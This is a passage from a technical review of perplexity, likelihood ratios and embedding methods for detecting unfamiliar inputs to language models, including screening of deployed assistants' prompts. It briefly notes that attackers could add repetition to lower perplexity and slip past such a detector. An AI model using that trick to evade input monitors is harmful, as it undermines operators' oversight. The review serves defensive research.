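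A detected shift may also be harmless. Perplexity separated SST-2 from Yelp almost perfectly, but the classifier trained on SST-2 was 93.8% accurate on SST-2 and 94.4% accurate on Yelp. Perplexity's AUROC was lower, at 0.946, for the shift from SNLI to RTE, which cut accuracy by 22.6 percentage points. Arora and colleagues suggest that for shifts like the one to Yelp, making the model work across domains may be better than detecting the change.

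In a further test, they treated five genres of MNLI as separate collections, which gives 20 pairs of training and test genres. Perplexity beat confidence on all 20, but its score for a given two genres could depend heavily on which one was used for training. A model fine-tuned on fiction detected articles from the magazine *Slate* with an AUROC of 0.816, whereas a model fine-tuned on *Slate* detected fiction with an AUROC of only 0.606. If *Slate*'s prose is harder to predict than fiction, its higher entropy would make *Slate* articles easier to detect and fiction harder to detect.

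### Small edits and repeated phrases

Arora and colleagues also used challenge sets, which other researchers had designed to expose weaknesses in classifiers. In these tests, MNLI was the in-distribution dataset, and most of the out-of-distribution examples were generated automatically using rules.

| Foreign examples | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs built from fixed templates | 0.983 | 0.550 |
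| "and false is not true" added | 0.445 | 0.605 |
| One misspelt word | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| "and true is true" added once | 0.424 | 0.617 |
| Questions of numerical reasoning | 0.275 | 0.758 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| First sentence repeated with an antonym | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Perplexity did very well on the templates and worse than chance on everything else. In the bottom row, a foreign example had the higher perplexity in fewer than one comparison in twenty, because its second sentence nearly repeats the first. Adding the phrase five times had a similar but weaker effect. Section 2 showed that repetition could lower perplexity in principle, and here, on a real test, it makes the detector usually rate the foreign example as more familiar. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition deliberately.

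For one of the challenge sets, people edited IMDB reviews as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.535 on this set, and confidence had 0.637. Changing a few words can reverse a text's meaning without making the text noticeably harder to predict.

### Perplexity of the output

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, judged perplexity more harshly, but their main perplexity score measures the model's output rather than its input. Their models summarise articles or translate sentences, and the score is the perplexity of the summary or translation, given the original text. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about a filter that checks prompts.

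They fine-tuned the summarisation model PEGASUS on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, then gave it text from five other sources. The table gives the AUROC for each source.

| Source of the input | Output perplexity |
|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.424 |
| Newsroom (38 news publications) | 0.665 |
| ForumSum (online forums) | 0.800 |
| SAMSum (casual dialogues) | 0.851 |
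| Reddit stories | 0.909 |

Output perplexity was reasonably good at identifying dialogues and Reddit stories as unfamiliar, but its scores for familiar and unfamiliar articles overlapped heavily. Summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles had lower perplexity than summaries of the BBC articles the model was fine-tuned for. One common failure may help explain this. For some CNN articles, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that is probably easy to predict.

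Output perplexity performed worse in translation. Ren and colleagues trained an English–French model on news and other text from a 2015 translation contest, then tested it on nine sets from other years or domains. The AUROC of output perplexity ranged from 0.343 on computing text to 0.657 on the Koran, and was below 0.5 on six of the nine sets.

Perplexity was a modest indicator of answer quality on familiar input and a weaker one on unfamiliar input. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate the summaries and compared the ratings with perplexity using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between low perplexity and high ratings was 0.256 for BBC articles, which were familiar to the model, and 0.068 for dialogues, which were not.

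Their alternative compares the model's internal representations (embeddings) of an input with those of familiar text. They average the vectors in the final layer of the encoder, which reads the input. They then measure the distance from this average to a Gaussian fitted to familiar inputs and subtract its distance to another Gaussian fitted to general web text. Compared with using the first distance alone, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.668 to 0.943 on noisy Reddit comments in the translation test.

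The subtraction can also make detection worse, as it did on legal texts, where it lowered the AUROC from 0.511 to 0.389. These texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, so it may be wrong to call them foreign. Perplexity was most useful when Ren and colleagues combined it with the embedding score. The sum of the two percentile ranks had a correlation of 0.415 with human ratings across familiar and foreign summaries together, compared with 0.300 for perplexity alone.

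### Text that pretraining already covered

Arora and colleagues started with a GPT-2 that had already been trained on a great deal of web text. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* that this pretraining data may have included the texts treated as out-of-distribution. Fine-tuning on film reviews lowers the loss on film reviews, but the model may still predict news or forum posts well because of its earlier training.

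A model trained from scratch on the familiar collection avoids this leak, but it learns from little text. Wu and colleagues argue that it may therefore represent the collection too loosely, so that foreign texts pass as familiar. As a compromise, they use knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the predictions of a teacher model, here a fine-tuned GPT-2. The student starts from random parameters and reads only familiar texts, but it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token and the teacher's internal vectors in several layers. After training, the detector discards the teacher and uses the student's mean token loss.

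| Collection | Fine-tuned | From scratch | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (requests to a digital assistant) | 0.898 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.927 | 0.966 | 0.980 |
| ROSTD (requests to a digital assistant) | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| 20 Newsgroups, mean of 6 splits | 0.766 | 0.839 | 0.858 |
| AG News, mean of 4 splits | 0.853 | 0.904 | 0.912 |

The distilled model came first and the fine-tuned model last in all 13 individual tests. Starting the student from pretrained GPT-2 instead of random parameters lowered its AUROC on SST from 0.980 to 0.941, which suggests that pretraining weakens detection. This drop does not prove that the test texts leaked into the pretraining data. Wu and colleagues also conjecture that a model that starts from pretrained parameters fits the familiar texts less closely.

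This result suggests that better language models will not necessarily make better detectors. A model that predicts nearly all text well is unlikely to give a high loss to text from outside one narrow collection. Distillation addresses this by discarding the model's general knowledge. The alternative is to keep that knowledge, measure how well it predicts the same text, and subtract that from the score.

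### Subtracting the loss under a general model

Suppose a hospital has a general model and a domain model made by fine-tuning it on the hospital's own letters. The hospital runs both models on the same two texts and measures the mean loss in nats per token.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the domain model | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Loss under the general model | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Perplexity under the domain model | 7.4 | 4.5 |
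| General loss minus domain loss | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Only text A looks like text from the hospital, although text B has the lower perplexity and a perplexity detector would treat it as more familiar. Training on the hospital's letters made A much easier to predict. It did not help with B, which the general model predicts slightly better than the domain model does. B might be a famous quotation or a standard cookie notice.

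The last row is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, averaged over tokens:

(1/n) ln [p_domain(x) / p_general(x)] = general loss − domain loss

For A, the domain model gives each token about 2.5 times the probability that the general model does, taking the geometric mean across tokens. Over 20 tokens, this makes the whole text about 66 million times as probable under the domain model. For B, the text is only 0.14 times as probable under the domain model over 20 tokens. Some papers put the general model's probability in the numerator instead, so a high score means the text is foreign to the domain.

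The subtraction removes whatever makes a text equally easy or hard for both models. The entropy of the source is part of both expected losses, so it cancels, leaving only the difference between the two mismatches described in the previous section. If the models share a tokeniser, as a fine-tuned model and its original normally do, how it splits the text affects both losses in the same way.

There is also a theoretical argument for using a ratio, which *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) bases on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma implies that if one knew a text's exact probability under both the familiar source and the foreign source, no detector with the same false-positive rate could catch more foreign texts than one based on the ratio of the two probabilities. Nobody knows the foreign source in advance,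 so the general model stands in for it. On this view, using the domain model's likelihood alone amounts to assuming that foreign text is random, with every string equally probable. A general language model is a better guess for most foreign text that people write.

The correction works less well for gibberish. Text C, a string of random characters, might have a loss of 9.0 nats under the domain model and 9.1 under the general one. Its perplexity under the domain model would be about 8,100, which any perplexity filter would catch. But its ratio score would be only 0.1, which ranks it as more typical of hospital text than text B. This happens because the ratio cancels out whatever difficulty the two models share, even when the text is very strange to both.

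### The origin in bacterial genomes

Jie Ren, who led the summarisation study, had earlier worked on the same problem in DNA. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues wanted to stop a classifier from confidently assigning bacteria from a newly discovered class to one it already knew. They trained a small sequence model on 250-letter stretches of DNA from 10 known classes of bacteria. The out-of-distribution test set contained 60 classes that biologists discovered after 2016.

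Likelihood alone gave an AUROC of only 0.626, mainly because it depended strongly on GC-content, the percentage of letters in a stretch of DNA that are G or C. GC-content varies from 16.5% to 75% between bacteria. A foreign stretch could therefore look familiar from its overall mix of letters, without containing any pattern specific to the known classes.

The remedy was a second model with the same design, trained on damaged copies of the same DNA. Ren and colleagues replaced letters at random, at a rate that usually worked best between 10% and 20%. This destroys most of the specific patterns but keeps broad statistics such as GC-content. If both models predict the background letters equally well, those letters contribute nothing to the ratio:

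ln [p(x) / p₀(x)] ≈ Σ ln [p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / p₀(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)]

Here p₀ is the second model, and the sum runs only over the letters that belong to specific patterns. These letters don't have to be marked, because the background letters cancel in the subtraction. In a real text, the two models will not predict the background equally well, so the cancellation is only approximate.

The ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755, the best result of any method compared, and its score was roughly independent of GC-content. But it is not a good detector. At a threshold that catches 80% of the new bacteria, it flags 47% of the known ones, down from 66% with likelihood alone. It did better on classes genetically further from the known ones.

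The gains on images were much larger. For models trained on pictures of clothes and tested on handwritten digits, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994. For models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles and tested on house numbers, it rose from 0.095 to 0.930. For the clothes and digits, the confounder was the number of black pixels, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood.

One weakness of the method is that somebody has to choose how heavily to corrupt the second model's training data. Ren and colleagues tuned the corruption rate on a separate set of out-of-distribution examples, which for the DNA data were 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. They report that simulated out-of-distribution data can also be used. The second model is trained on the same data as the first, with detail removed by the corruption, so it is not "more general" in the sense of having seen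 more data.

### Fine-tuned against pretrained models

In 2020, Gangal and colleagues adapted the idea to text with two small language models, one trained on random combinations of words. A large pretrained model is a more natural second model, because anyone who fine-tunes one already has both models for the ratio. An early attempt with GPT-2 performed worse than another method. Zhang and colleagues repeated it with Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and got much better results. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

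| Familiar text | Foreign text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD requests | Requests outside its scope | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS requests | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 requests | Requests outside its scope | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ling emails | Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 |
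| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| SpamAssassin emails | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| SMS messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The ratio scored 1.000 with all seven collections that Zhang and colleagues compared with 20 Newsgroups. It also did well on the assistant requests, where the shift is semantic and perplexity should be weakest. Its advantage over likelihood is smaller than it appears in the table, because the likelihood column uses the probability of the whole text, not the average per token, which makes short texts look familiar. Zhang and colleagues attribute the column's scores near zero to the length of the newsgroup posts.

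Perplexity would be a fairer baseline, but their tables leave it out. Results from Wu and colleagues suggest roughly what it might have scored. Plain perplexity from a fine-tuned GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.898 on CLINC150 and 0.987 on ROSTD, far closer to the ratio than Llama's raw likelihood was. Wu and colleagues' distilled student reached 0.925 on CLINC150, slightly above the ratio's 0.917, although Llama 2 has about sixty times as many parameters. The two papers may have divided the data differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

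Length could also have helped the ratio. Zhang and colleagues define the ratio as a total over the text, so a long newsgroup post can build up a larger advantage for the fine-tuned model than a short film-review sentence can. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio also perfectly separated the newsgroup posts from IMDB reviews, which are whole paragraphs.

The ratio's assumption about foreign text fails on the two spam collections where it did worse. Spammers deliberately misspell words in text messages, and SpamAssassin's emails are full of headers and other structured data. Both are unlike ordinary prose, so the general model probably predicts them badly too, as with text C. When Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the second model on examples of spam, the AUROC on text messages rose to 1.000. But the ratio then works as an ordinary spam detector, which is useful only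 if the operator knows what kind of text to look for.

The paper argues that the method improves with scale, since the GPT-2 version performed worse, but its comparison of two sizes of Llama 2 gives little support for this. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters barely changed the results on assistant requests and, when no spam was available for training, worsened them on three of the four spam collections.

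The test closest to screening prompts was the least encouraging. Zhang and colleagues took chat models specialised in mathematics, law and medicine, and tried to detect questions from outside each specialism. Using the question alone, the ratio had an AUROC below 0.5 in 10 of 18 comparisons, and as low as 0.054 for a mathematics model given general yes-or-no questions. They attribute this to the questions being short, but too little information would give an AUROC near 0.5, and 0.054 means the ratio ranked most pairs of questions in the wrong order.

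To solve this, they let the fine-tuned model answer and then computed the ratio on the answer. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, a mathematics model produced an irrelevant calculation about percentages of states, which gives the detector more evidence that the question is unfamiliar. With general yes-or-no questions as the out-of-distribution set, this method raised the law model's AUROC from 0.387 to 0.888 but lowered the medical model's from 0.927 to 0.801. No version of the ratio was best in every test, and a version that needs an answer can't be used to stop a prompt before the model responds.

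Llama 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, so these results don't establish how well the ratio works with current models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still lists the ratio among methods for language models and reports that fine-tuning on familiar data can improve detection, but this isn't a new measurement.

### A general assistant has no narrow domain

In the cases where the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned and a pretrained model worked well, the fine-tuning covered a narrow domain, such as newsgroup posts or one company's email, while the pretraining had covered far more. Zhang and colleagues justify the method by treating the domain as a small part of human language. This reasoning doesn't fit a general assistant, because people ask it for poems, tax advice, code and recipes in dozens of languages, which makes its domain nearly as wide as the pretrained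 model's.

An operator could divide the probability the assistant gives an input by the probability given by the pretrained model it was built from. The ratio would then mainly reflect what later training changed. That training is often aimed at the assistant's answers and may not teach it which questions are usual. A recipe request, a legal query and a request unlike anything in the training data might all have a log ratio near zero. Scoring questions alone gave poor results even for chat models with clear specialisms, so it may work poorly here too.

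A larger model from another company would not solve the problem either. It would probably predict most text better than the assistant does, with a wider margin on difficult text, so the ratio would partly measure the gap in ability. If a prompt is unfamiliar to both models, neither has the knowledge that the comparison needs. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection, that ratio methods assume the base model covers every anomaly. It also calls these methods computationally prohibitive, but that seems less serious because both models in the ratio can be much smaller than the assistant they protect.

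Researchers can create a domain by deciding what counts as normal use. Ganguly and colleagues collected about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public sets of instructions and treated these as the familiar source. Their detector uses embeddings from three separate models rather than token loss. It compares each prompt's position with those of its nearest neighbours and flags prompts in unusual places. While catching 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval collection, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

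Some of this success may come from background shift. The harmless prompts are instructions to an assistant and the offensive texts are social-media posts, so a detector could separate them by genre without recognising offence. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer wrongful refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that look harmful. This partly answers the objection. Fine-tuning a small language model on the same 40,000 prompts would provide the in-domain model for a likelihood ratio, but the result would also depend on whose prompts were collected.

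*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) presents a method designed to detect whether a particular text was in a model's pretraining data. Low loss alone can't show this, because models generalise to text they haven't seen. The method therefore corrects the loss with the entropy of the same model's predictions, so that a low loss counts differently depending on how uncertain the model was. This would suit a general assistant, because it doesn't require a second, broader model. However, the method is meant to detect whether the model read that exact text, and a new request can be of a familiar kind without having appeared in the training data.

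## Using token loss to measure how new deployed inputs are

Unlike the researchers in the tests above, someone running a deployed assistant doesn't know in advance which inputs are unfamiliar to the model. Searching the training data could show which kinds of text were rare in it, and token loss is an attractive substitute for that search.

### A substitute for searching the training data

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) give the usual reasons for measuring perplexity instead of searching the training data in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*. Many developers keep their training data private, and searching public data takes a lot of computation. OPT, a family of open models from Meta, trained on about 180 billion tokens, and the multilingual model Bloom trained on about 366 billion.

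An exact search also finds few matches. Only 9 of Gonen and colleagues' 108 prompts for classifying a news article appeared word for word in OPT's training data. Many of the other 99 probably resemble some common phrasing, but their exact counts are all zero. Perplexity gives each prompt its own value and takes similar phrasings into account, because training on one phrasing also makes similar ones more probable. However, perplexity also depends on how predictable the text is, regardless of its frequency.

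### Truthfulness probes on altered statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used perplexity as a stand-in for rarity to test whether a model's knowledge holds up when the wording changes. Their probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, predicted whether a statement was true.

The statements came from four collections. True-False contains simple claims about subjects such as cities and animals, and the other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) supplied questions paired with a candidate answer. Haller and colleagues altered the statements in several ways:

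- between one and five typing errors
- a stray punctuation mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters
- the word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*
- negation, which also reverses whether the statement is true
- machine translation into French or Spanish

For each altered version of a collection, they calculated the average perplexity of the statements and the AUROC of a probe. They trained a new probe on each version, so a low AUROC could not be due simply to a probe trained on clean text failing on typing errors. Some probes were linear and others were small neural networks. In a third method, P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

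On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise the fall as the slope of a regression line, and these are some of their slopes for the neural-network probe:

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
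| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

They conclude that representations of truth degrade regardless of the model. That seems too strong for Gemma 3 4B, whose four slopes are all within about one standard error of zero. Either its knowledge is more robust, or its perplexity is a poor measure of these alterations.

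The signs of the slopes are more informative than their sizes, which are hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but several are below −1. That is impossible if both variables in a regression with one predictor are standardised, because the slope then equals the correlation.

An alarm based on perplexity can miss translated inputs, even when translation makes a probe less accurate. With Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, typing errors, punctuation and Yoda's word order lowered the neural-network probe's AUROC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered AUROC more but caused no measurable rise in perplexity.

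### The check against Dolma

OLMo's developers have published its training data, a corpus called Dolma, so Haller and colleagues could compare perplexity with actual counts. They split each statement into all its runs of six consecutive tokens, known as 6-grams, and looked up how often each run occurs in Dolma. A statement with m such runs and counts c₁ to cₘ gets the score

log [(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) / m]

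OLMo 7B Instruct tended to have lower average perplexity on versions of True-False with more common 6-grams. Across versions, the correlation between average 6-gram score and average perplexity was −0.69, but it was calculated from only 12 averages, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.91 to −0.19.

The alterations themselves may produce much of this correlation. A typing error changes every 6-gram that contains it and also makes the text harder to predict. A monitor would more often need to recognise well-formed text on a rare subject, which is a different task.

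Haller and colleagues also publish averages for the 57 topics in MMLU, which come closer to that test. Across these averages, the correlation between the 6-gram score and Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity is about −0.59, with some large exceptions. Formal logic has the lowest 6-gram score (3.44) and moral scenarios has the second highest (11.79), but formal logic has slightly lower perplexity (12.27 against 13.27).

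The main finding also holds when 6-gram counts replace perplexity as the measure of familiarity. For OLMo 7B Instruct on True-False, the AUROC fell as 6-grams became rarer, with a slope of 0.91 for the neural-network probe and 0.36 for P(True). The slopes are positive because a high count means familiar text. The decline is less steep than with perplexity, for which OLMo's slopes are −1.37 and −0.54. Haller and colleagues say it is steeper, but the perplexity slopes they quote for comparison, −0.46 and −0.64, are the ones they report for Llama 3.1 8B.

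### Averages and single inputs

The correlation of −0.69 is between averages, so if one large batch of statements has a higher mean perplexity than another, its wording is probably rarer in the corpus. The correlation for single statements could be far weaker. If only a tenth of the variance in each measure were between the versions, and the two measures were unrelated within a version, the correlation across single statements would be about −0.07. The perplexity of one statement would then be almost useless as a guide to how rare its wording was.

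A small shift in mean loss can be detectable across many prompts even when loss is a poor way to identify individual new prompts. Suppose that new prompts have a mean loss 0.06 nats higher than old ones, and that the losses of individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats in both groups. With 1,000 prompts in each group, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. But using loss to classify single prompts as new or old would give an AUROC of about 0.53.

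### Prompt wording, number frequency and accuracy

Earlier support for the proxy came from task performance. If models do better on familiar prompts and perplexity measures familiarity, prompts with lower perplexity should work better. Gonen and colleagues tested this on nine tasks. They wrote a few prompts for each task, then created variants by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and by translating them into other languages and back. This gave 94 to 178 wordings per task. They averaged the perplexity of each wording over 1,000 examples of the task.

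For news classification with the largest OPT model, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77. For single-word translation, the correlation between perplexity and the log probability of the right answer was between −0.44 and −0.48 in all nine languages. Prompt length correlated only weakly with performance, and nearly all the correlations were statistically insignificant, so it does not explain these results.

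Other tasks showed the opposite relationship. For film reviews, prompts with higher perplexity gave the correct label a higher log probability, with a correlation of 0.35. In translation, formatting accounts for part of the effect. Prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and worked better, and among those prompts the correlation weakened to between −0.28 and −0.38.

Choosing the three wordings with the lowest perplexity improved average accuracy over the hand-written prompts by 1.8 percentage points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, but it lowered Bloom's accuracy on news classification by 12.5 points. *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) compared prompts that had the same meaning but different grammar or synonyms, and found that neither perplexity nor word frequency generally explained performance. These results suggest that perplexity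 is useful for choosing between wordings on some tasks, but not in general.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appear in the Pile, a public training corpus, instead of using a proxy. They gave GPT-J-6B, a model trained on the Pile, two worked examples and then asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. Its average accuracy was 35.9%, but it was 77.6 percentage points more accurate when the first number was in the most frequent tenth than when it was in the least frequent tenth. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points. Frequent numbers, such as 10 and 20, may also be easier to multiply, so frequency may not be the whole cause.

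Haller and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for using perplexity, but it also suggests that perplexity could miss large differences in accuracy. GPT-J-6B was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23. If 24 is twice as probable as 23 at that point in the question, the loss on that token differs by 0.69 nats, which changes the perplexity of a ten-token question by only 7%.

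### Text written after training

Text written after a model's training period is a natural test because the model can't have trained on it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a model on documents dated up to September 2017 and tested it on documents from 2018 and 2019. They compared it with a control model of the same design, trained on the same amount of text, including documents from the test period.

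| Test documents | Control model | Older model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The figures are perplexities per word. The gap between the models widened as the test documents got further from the training period. Lazaridou and colleagues did not rely on the older model's perplexity alone, because some months contained longer documents, which raised perplexity regardless of how new their content was.

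Even the 16% increase in perplexity is only 0.15 nats per word, far less than the difference made by changing one word of a four-word sentence in an earlier example. It would therefore be very hard to infer a single article's date from its perplexity, though the average over thousands of articles clearly shows that a model is outdated.

Researchers use this pattern to estimate when a model's knowledge ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies a method by Cheng and colleagues. The method scores dated versions of the same material and takes the month with the lowest relative perplexity as the model's effective cutoff. According to *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), these effective cutoffs often differ from the ones developers report.

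Two benchmarks that measure accuracy instead of loss suggest that the effect of newer inputs depends on the subject. *FinCutBench* (2026) asks financial questions about successive months. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 percentage points between the first four months of the benchmark's test window and the last four. The accuracy of older Qwen2.5 models, all released before the window began, fell by only 3.9 points on the same questions, so harder questions explain little of GPT-6 Astra's drop. But *Test of Time* (2025) found no consistent fall in accuracy on mathematics and physics questions after models' cutoffs, perhaps because a new mathematics problem can be much like older ones.

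### Published scores for real users' prompts

Researchers have published token loss on real user prompts, but only as averages over collections. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to users who agreed to be recorded. To see how well different collections cover one another, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each collection and measured its average loss on the first user prompt of conversations in the others. The model trained on WildChat had the lowest loss on two of the other collections, Open Assistant and ShareGPT, excluding models trained on those collections themselves.

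*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports perplexities for user messages from WildChat and from PRISM, another collection of conversations. Naous, Laban and colleagues trained UserLM, a model that imitates users, on other WildChat users' messages. "Summary" in the table means the model also received a short description of what the user wanted.

| Reference model | WildChat | WildChat, summary | PRISM | PRISM, summary |
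|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 37.68 | 29.09 | 84.00 | 53.54 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.29 | 48.13 | 89.98 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Instruct | 26.08 | 16.08 | 35.02 | 20.80 |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 26.19 | 21.40 | 40.25 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-8b | 5.60 | 4.33 | 14.92 | 7.42 |

The same WildChat messages have a perplexity of 5.60 under one reference model and 98.29 under another. The choice of reference model can also change whether WildChat or PRISM has the higher perplexity. Naous and colleagues write that every model has higher perplexity on PRISM, but their figures for the base version of Llama 3 8B are lower on PRISM, both with and without the summary.

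No AI company appears to have published token losses for the live traffic of its own assistant. WildChat is only a partial substitute because its users knew that researchers would record their conversations. It also contains many near-duplicates, and a few heavily repeated prompts could shift the average loss if they are not removed. Naous and colleagues removed about a fifth of its English conversations as near-duplicates.

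### Choosing what to score

A base model, one without chat training, is the natural reference for comparing a prompt with pretraining text. A chat-tuned model is closer to the deployed model. In the table, the Instruct models have lower perplexity on user messages than the base models of the same size, but chat training may not be the reason. Naous and colleagues told the Instruct models to imitate a user, and they chose the wording of that instruction because it gave low perplexity on WildChat.

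The chat template, which is the set of markers that separates the system prompt, the user's message and the assistant's answer, also affects token loss. A base model may have been trained on few such markers, so they could raise its loss on the words that follow. For a chat-tuned model, leaving the markers out makes the input unusual. In preliminary tests of language models on dialogue, *Information Value* (2023) found that the marker placed between turns affected perplexity, and used the one that gave the lowest perplexity. For monitoring, keeping the same template every time is more important than finding the best one.

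Averaging over the whole prompt can bury the user's words under the operator's. Suppose a system prompt has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 1 nat, and the user adds 100 tokens. If the user's tokens have a mean loss of 3 nats, the perplexity of the whole prompt is 3.3, and if they have a mean loss of 5 nats it is 4.1. Over the user's tokens alone, the two figures are 20 and 148. The better choice is usually to let the model read everything but average only over the user's tokens:

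user loss = −(1/|U|) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over U, the set of token positions in the user's text, and |U| is the number of those positions. The system prompt still affects the score because it changes the probabilities the model assigns to the user's tokens. Rewriting the system prompt may therefore change every user's score at once.

Comparisons of token loss need to control for prompt length, but no single correction works for all datasets. In Haller and colleagues' topic averages, perplexity is between 5.0 and 8.5 for the five topics with the longest statements and between 11.5 and 19.3 for the nine with the shortest. By contrast, longer documents had higher perplexity in Lazaridou and colleagues' collections. User prompts in WildChat average 296 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,609, so it makes sense to compare only prompts of similar length.

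The language an input is written in can largely determine where it ranks by perplexity. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) found that high-perplexity prompts contained more non-English characters than low-perplexity prompts, under both Qwen2.5 and Llama models. Only 53% of the turns in WildChat are in English, so an alarm based on their raw perplexity could easily flag people for the language they write in.

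Genre needs similar treatment because code, legal text and chat differ in predictability. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports perplexity separately for 11 collections, including Wikipedia articles, court cases and computer code. An operator could do the same for categories of use, although sorting live prompts into categories would introduce errors.

### Comparing matched groups

An absolute score reflects novelty and all of these other influences. Comparing groups of inputs can remove many of the other influences if the groups have the same mix of languages, genres and lengths and are scored with the same reference model and template. For example, an operator might compare this month's short English coding questions with last month's. A rise in mean loss would be better evidence that the questions had changed than any single perplexity.

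Matching will never be perfect, so it helps to add a control model. Let A be the model of interest and B a model that has already trained on the newer kind of text:

excess rise = [loss_A(new) − loss_A(old)] − [loss_B(new) − loss_B(old)]

If the new prompts are simply harder to predict, both models' losses should rise by similar amounts and the excess should be near zero. If A's loss rises more, the new prompts probably contain something that B has learned and A has not. Lazaridou and colleagues' comparison uses this principle. It is closely related to the likelihood ratio, and both methods need a suitable second model, which is hard to find.

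Comparing paired answers gives even tighter control. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) examined why chat models give much poorer answers under a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas. For 20 pairs of a question and a restriction, it used the matching base model to measure the perplexity of restricted and unrestricted answers to the same question. It argued that if full answers without commas were out of distribution, their perplexity should be far higher than that of ordinary answers. The pairing controls well for differences between questions. The paper concludes that improbable text did not cause the collapse in some models, but this conclusion concerns probability under the base model and does not establish that the restricted text was familiar.

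Even when loss clearly rises across a group of prompts, someone still has to read a sample of them to find the cause, which could be a new product name, an influx of users who type carelessly or a widely shared prompt template.

### Whether the loss falls on the tokens that matter

Two texts can differ in mean loss for reasons unrelated to what an investigator is studying. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* using pairs of sentences that differ in only one or a few "pivotal" tokens, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". If the model is reacting to the grammar, most of the difference in perplexity should come from the last word.

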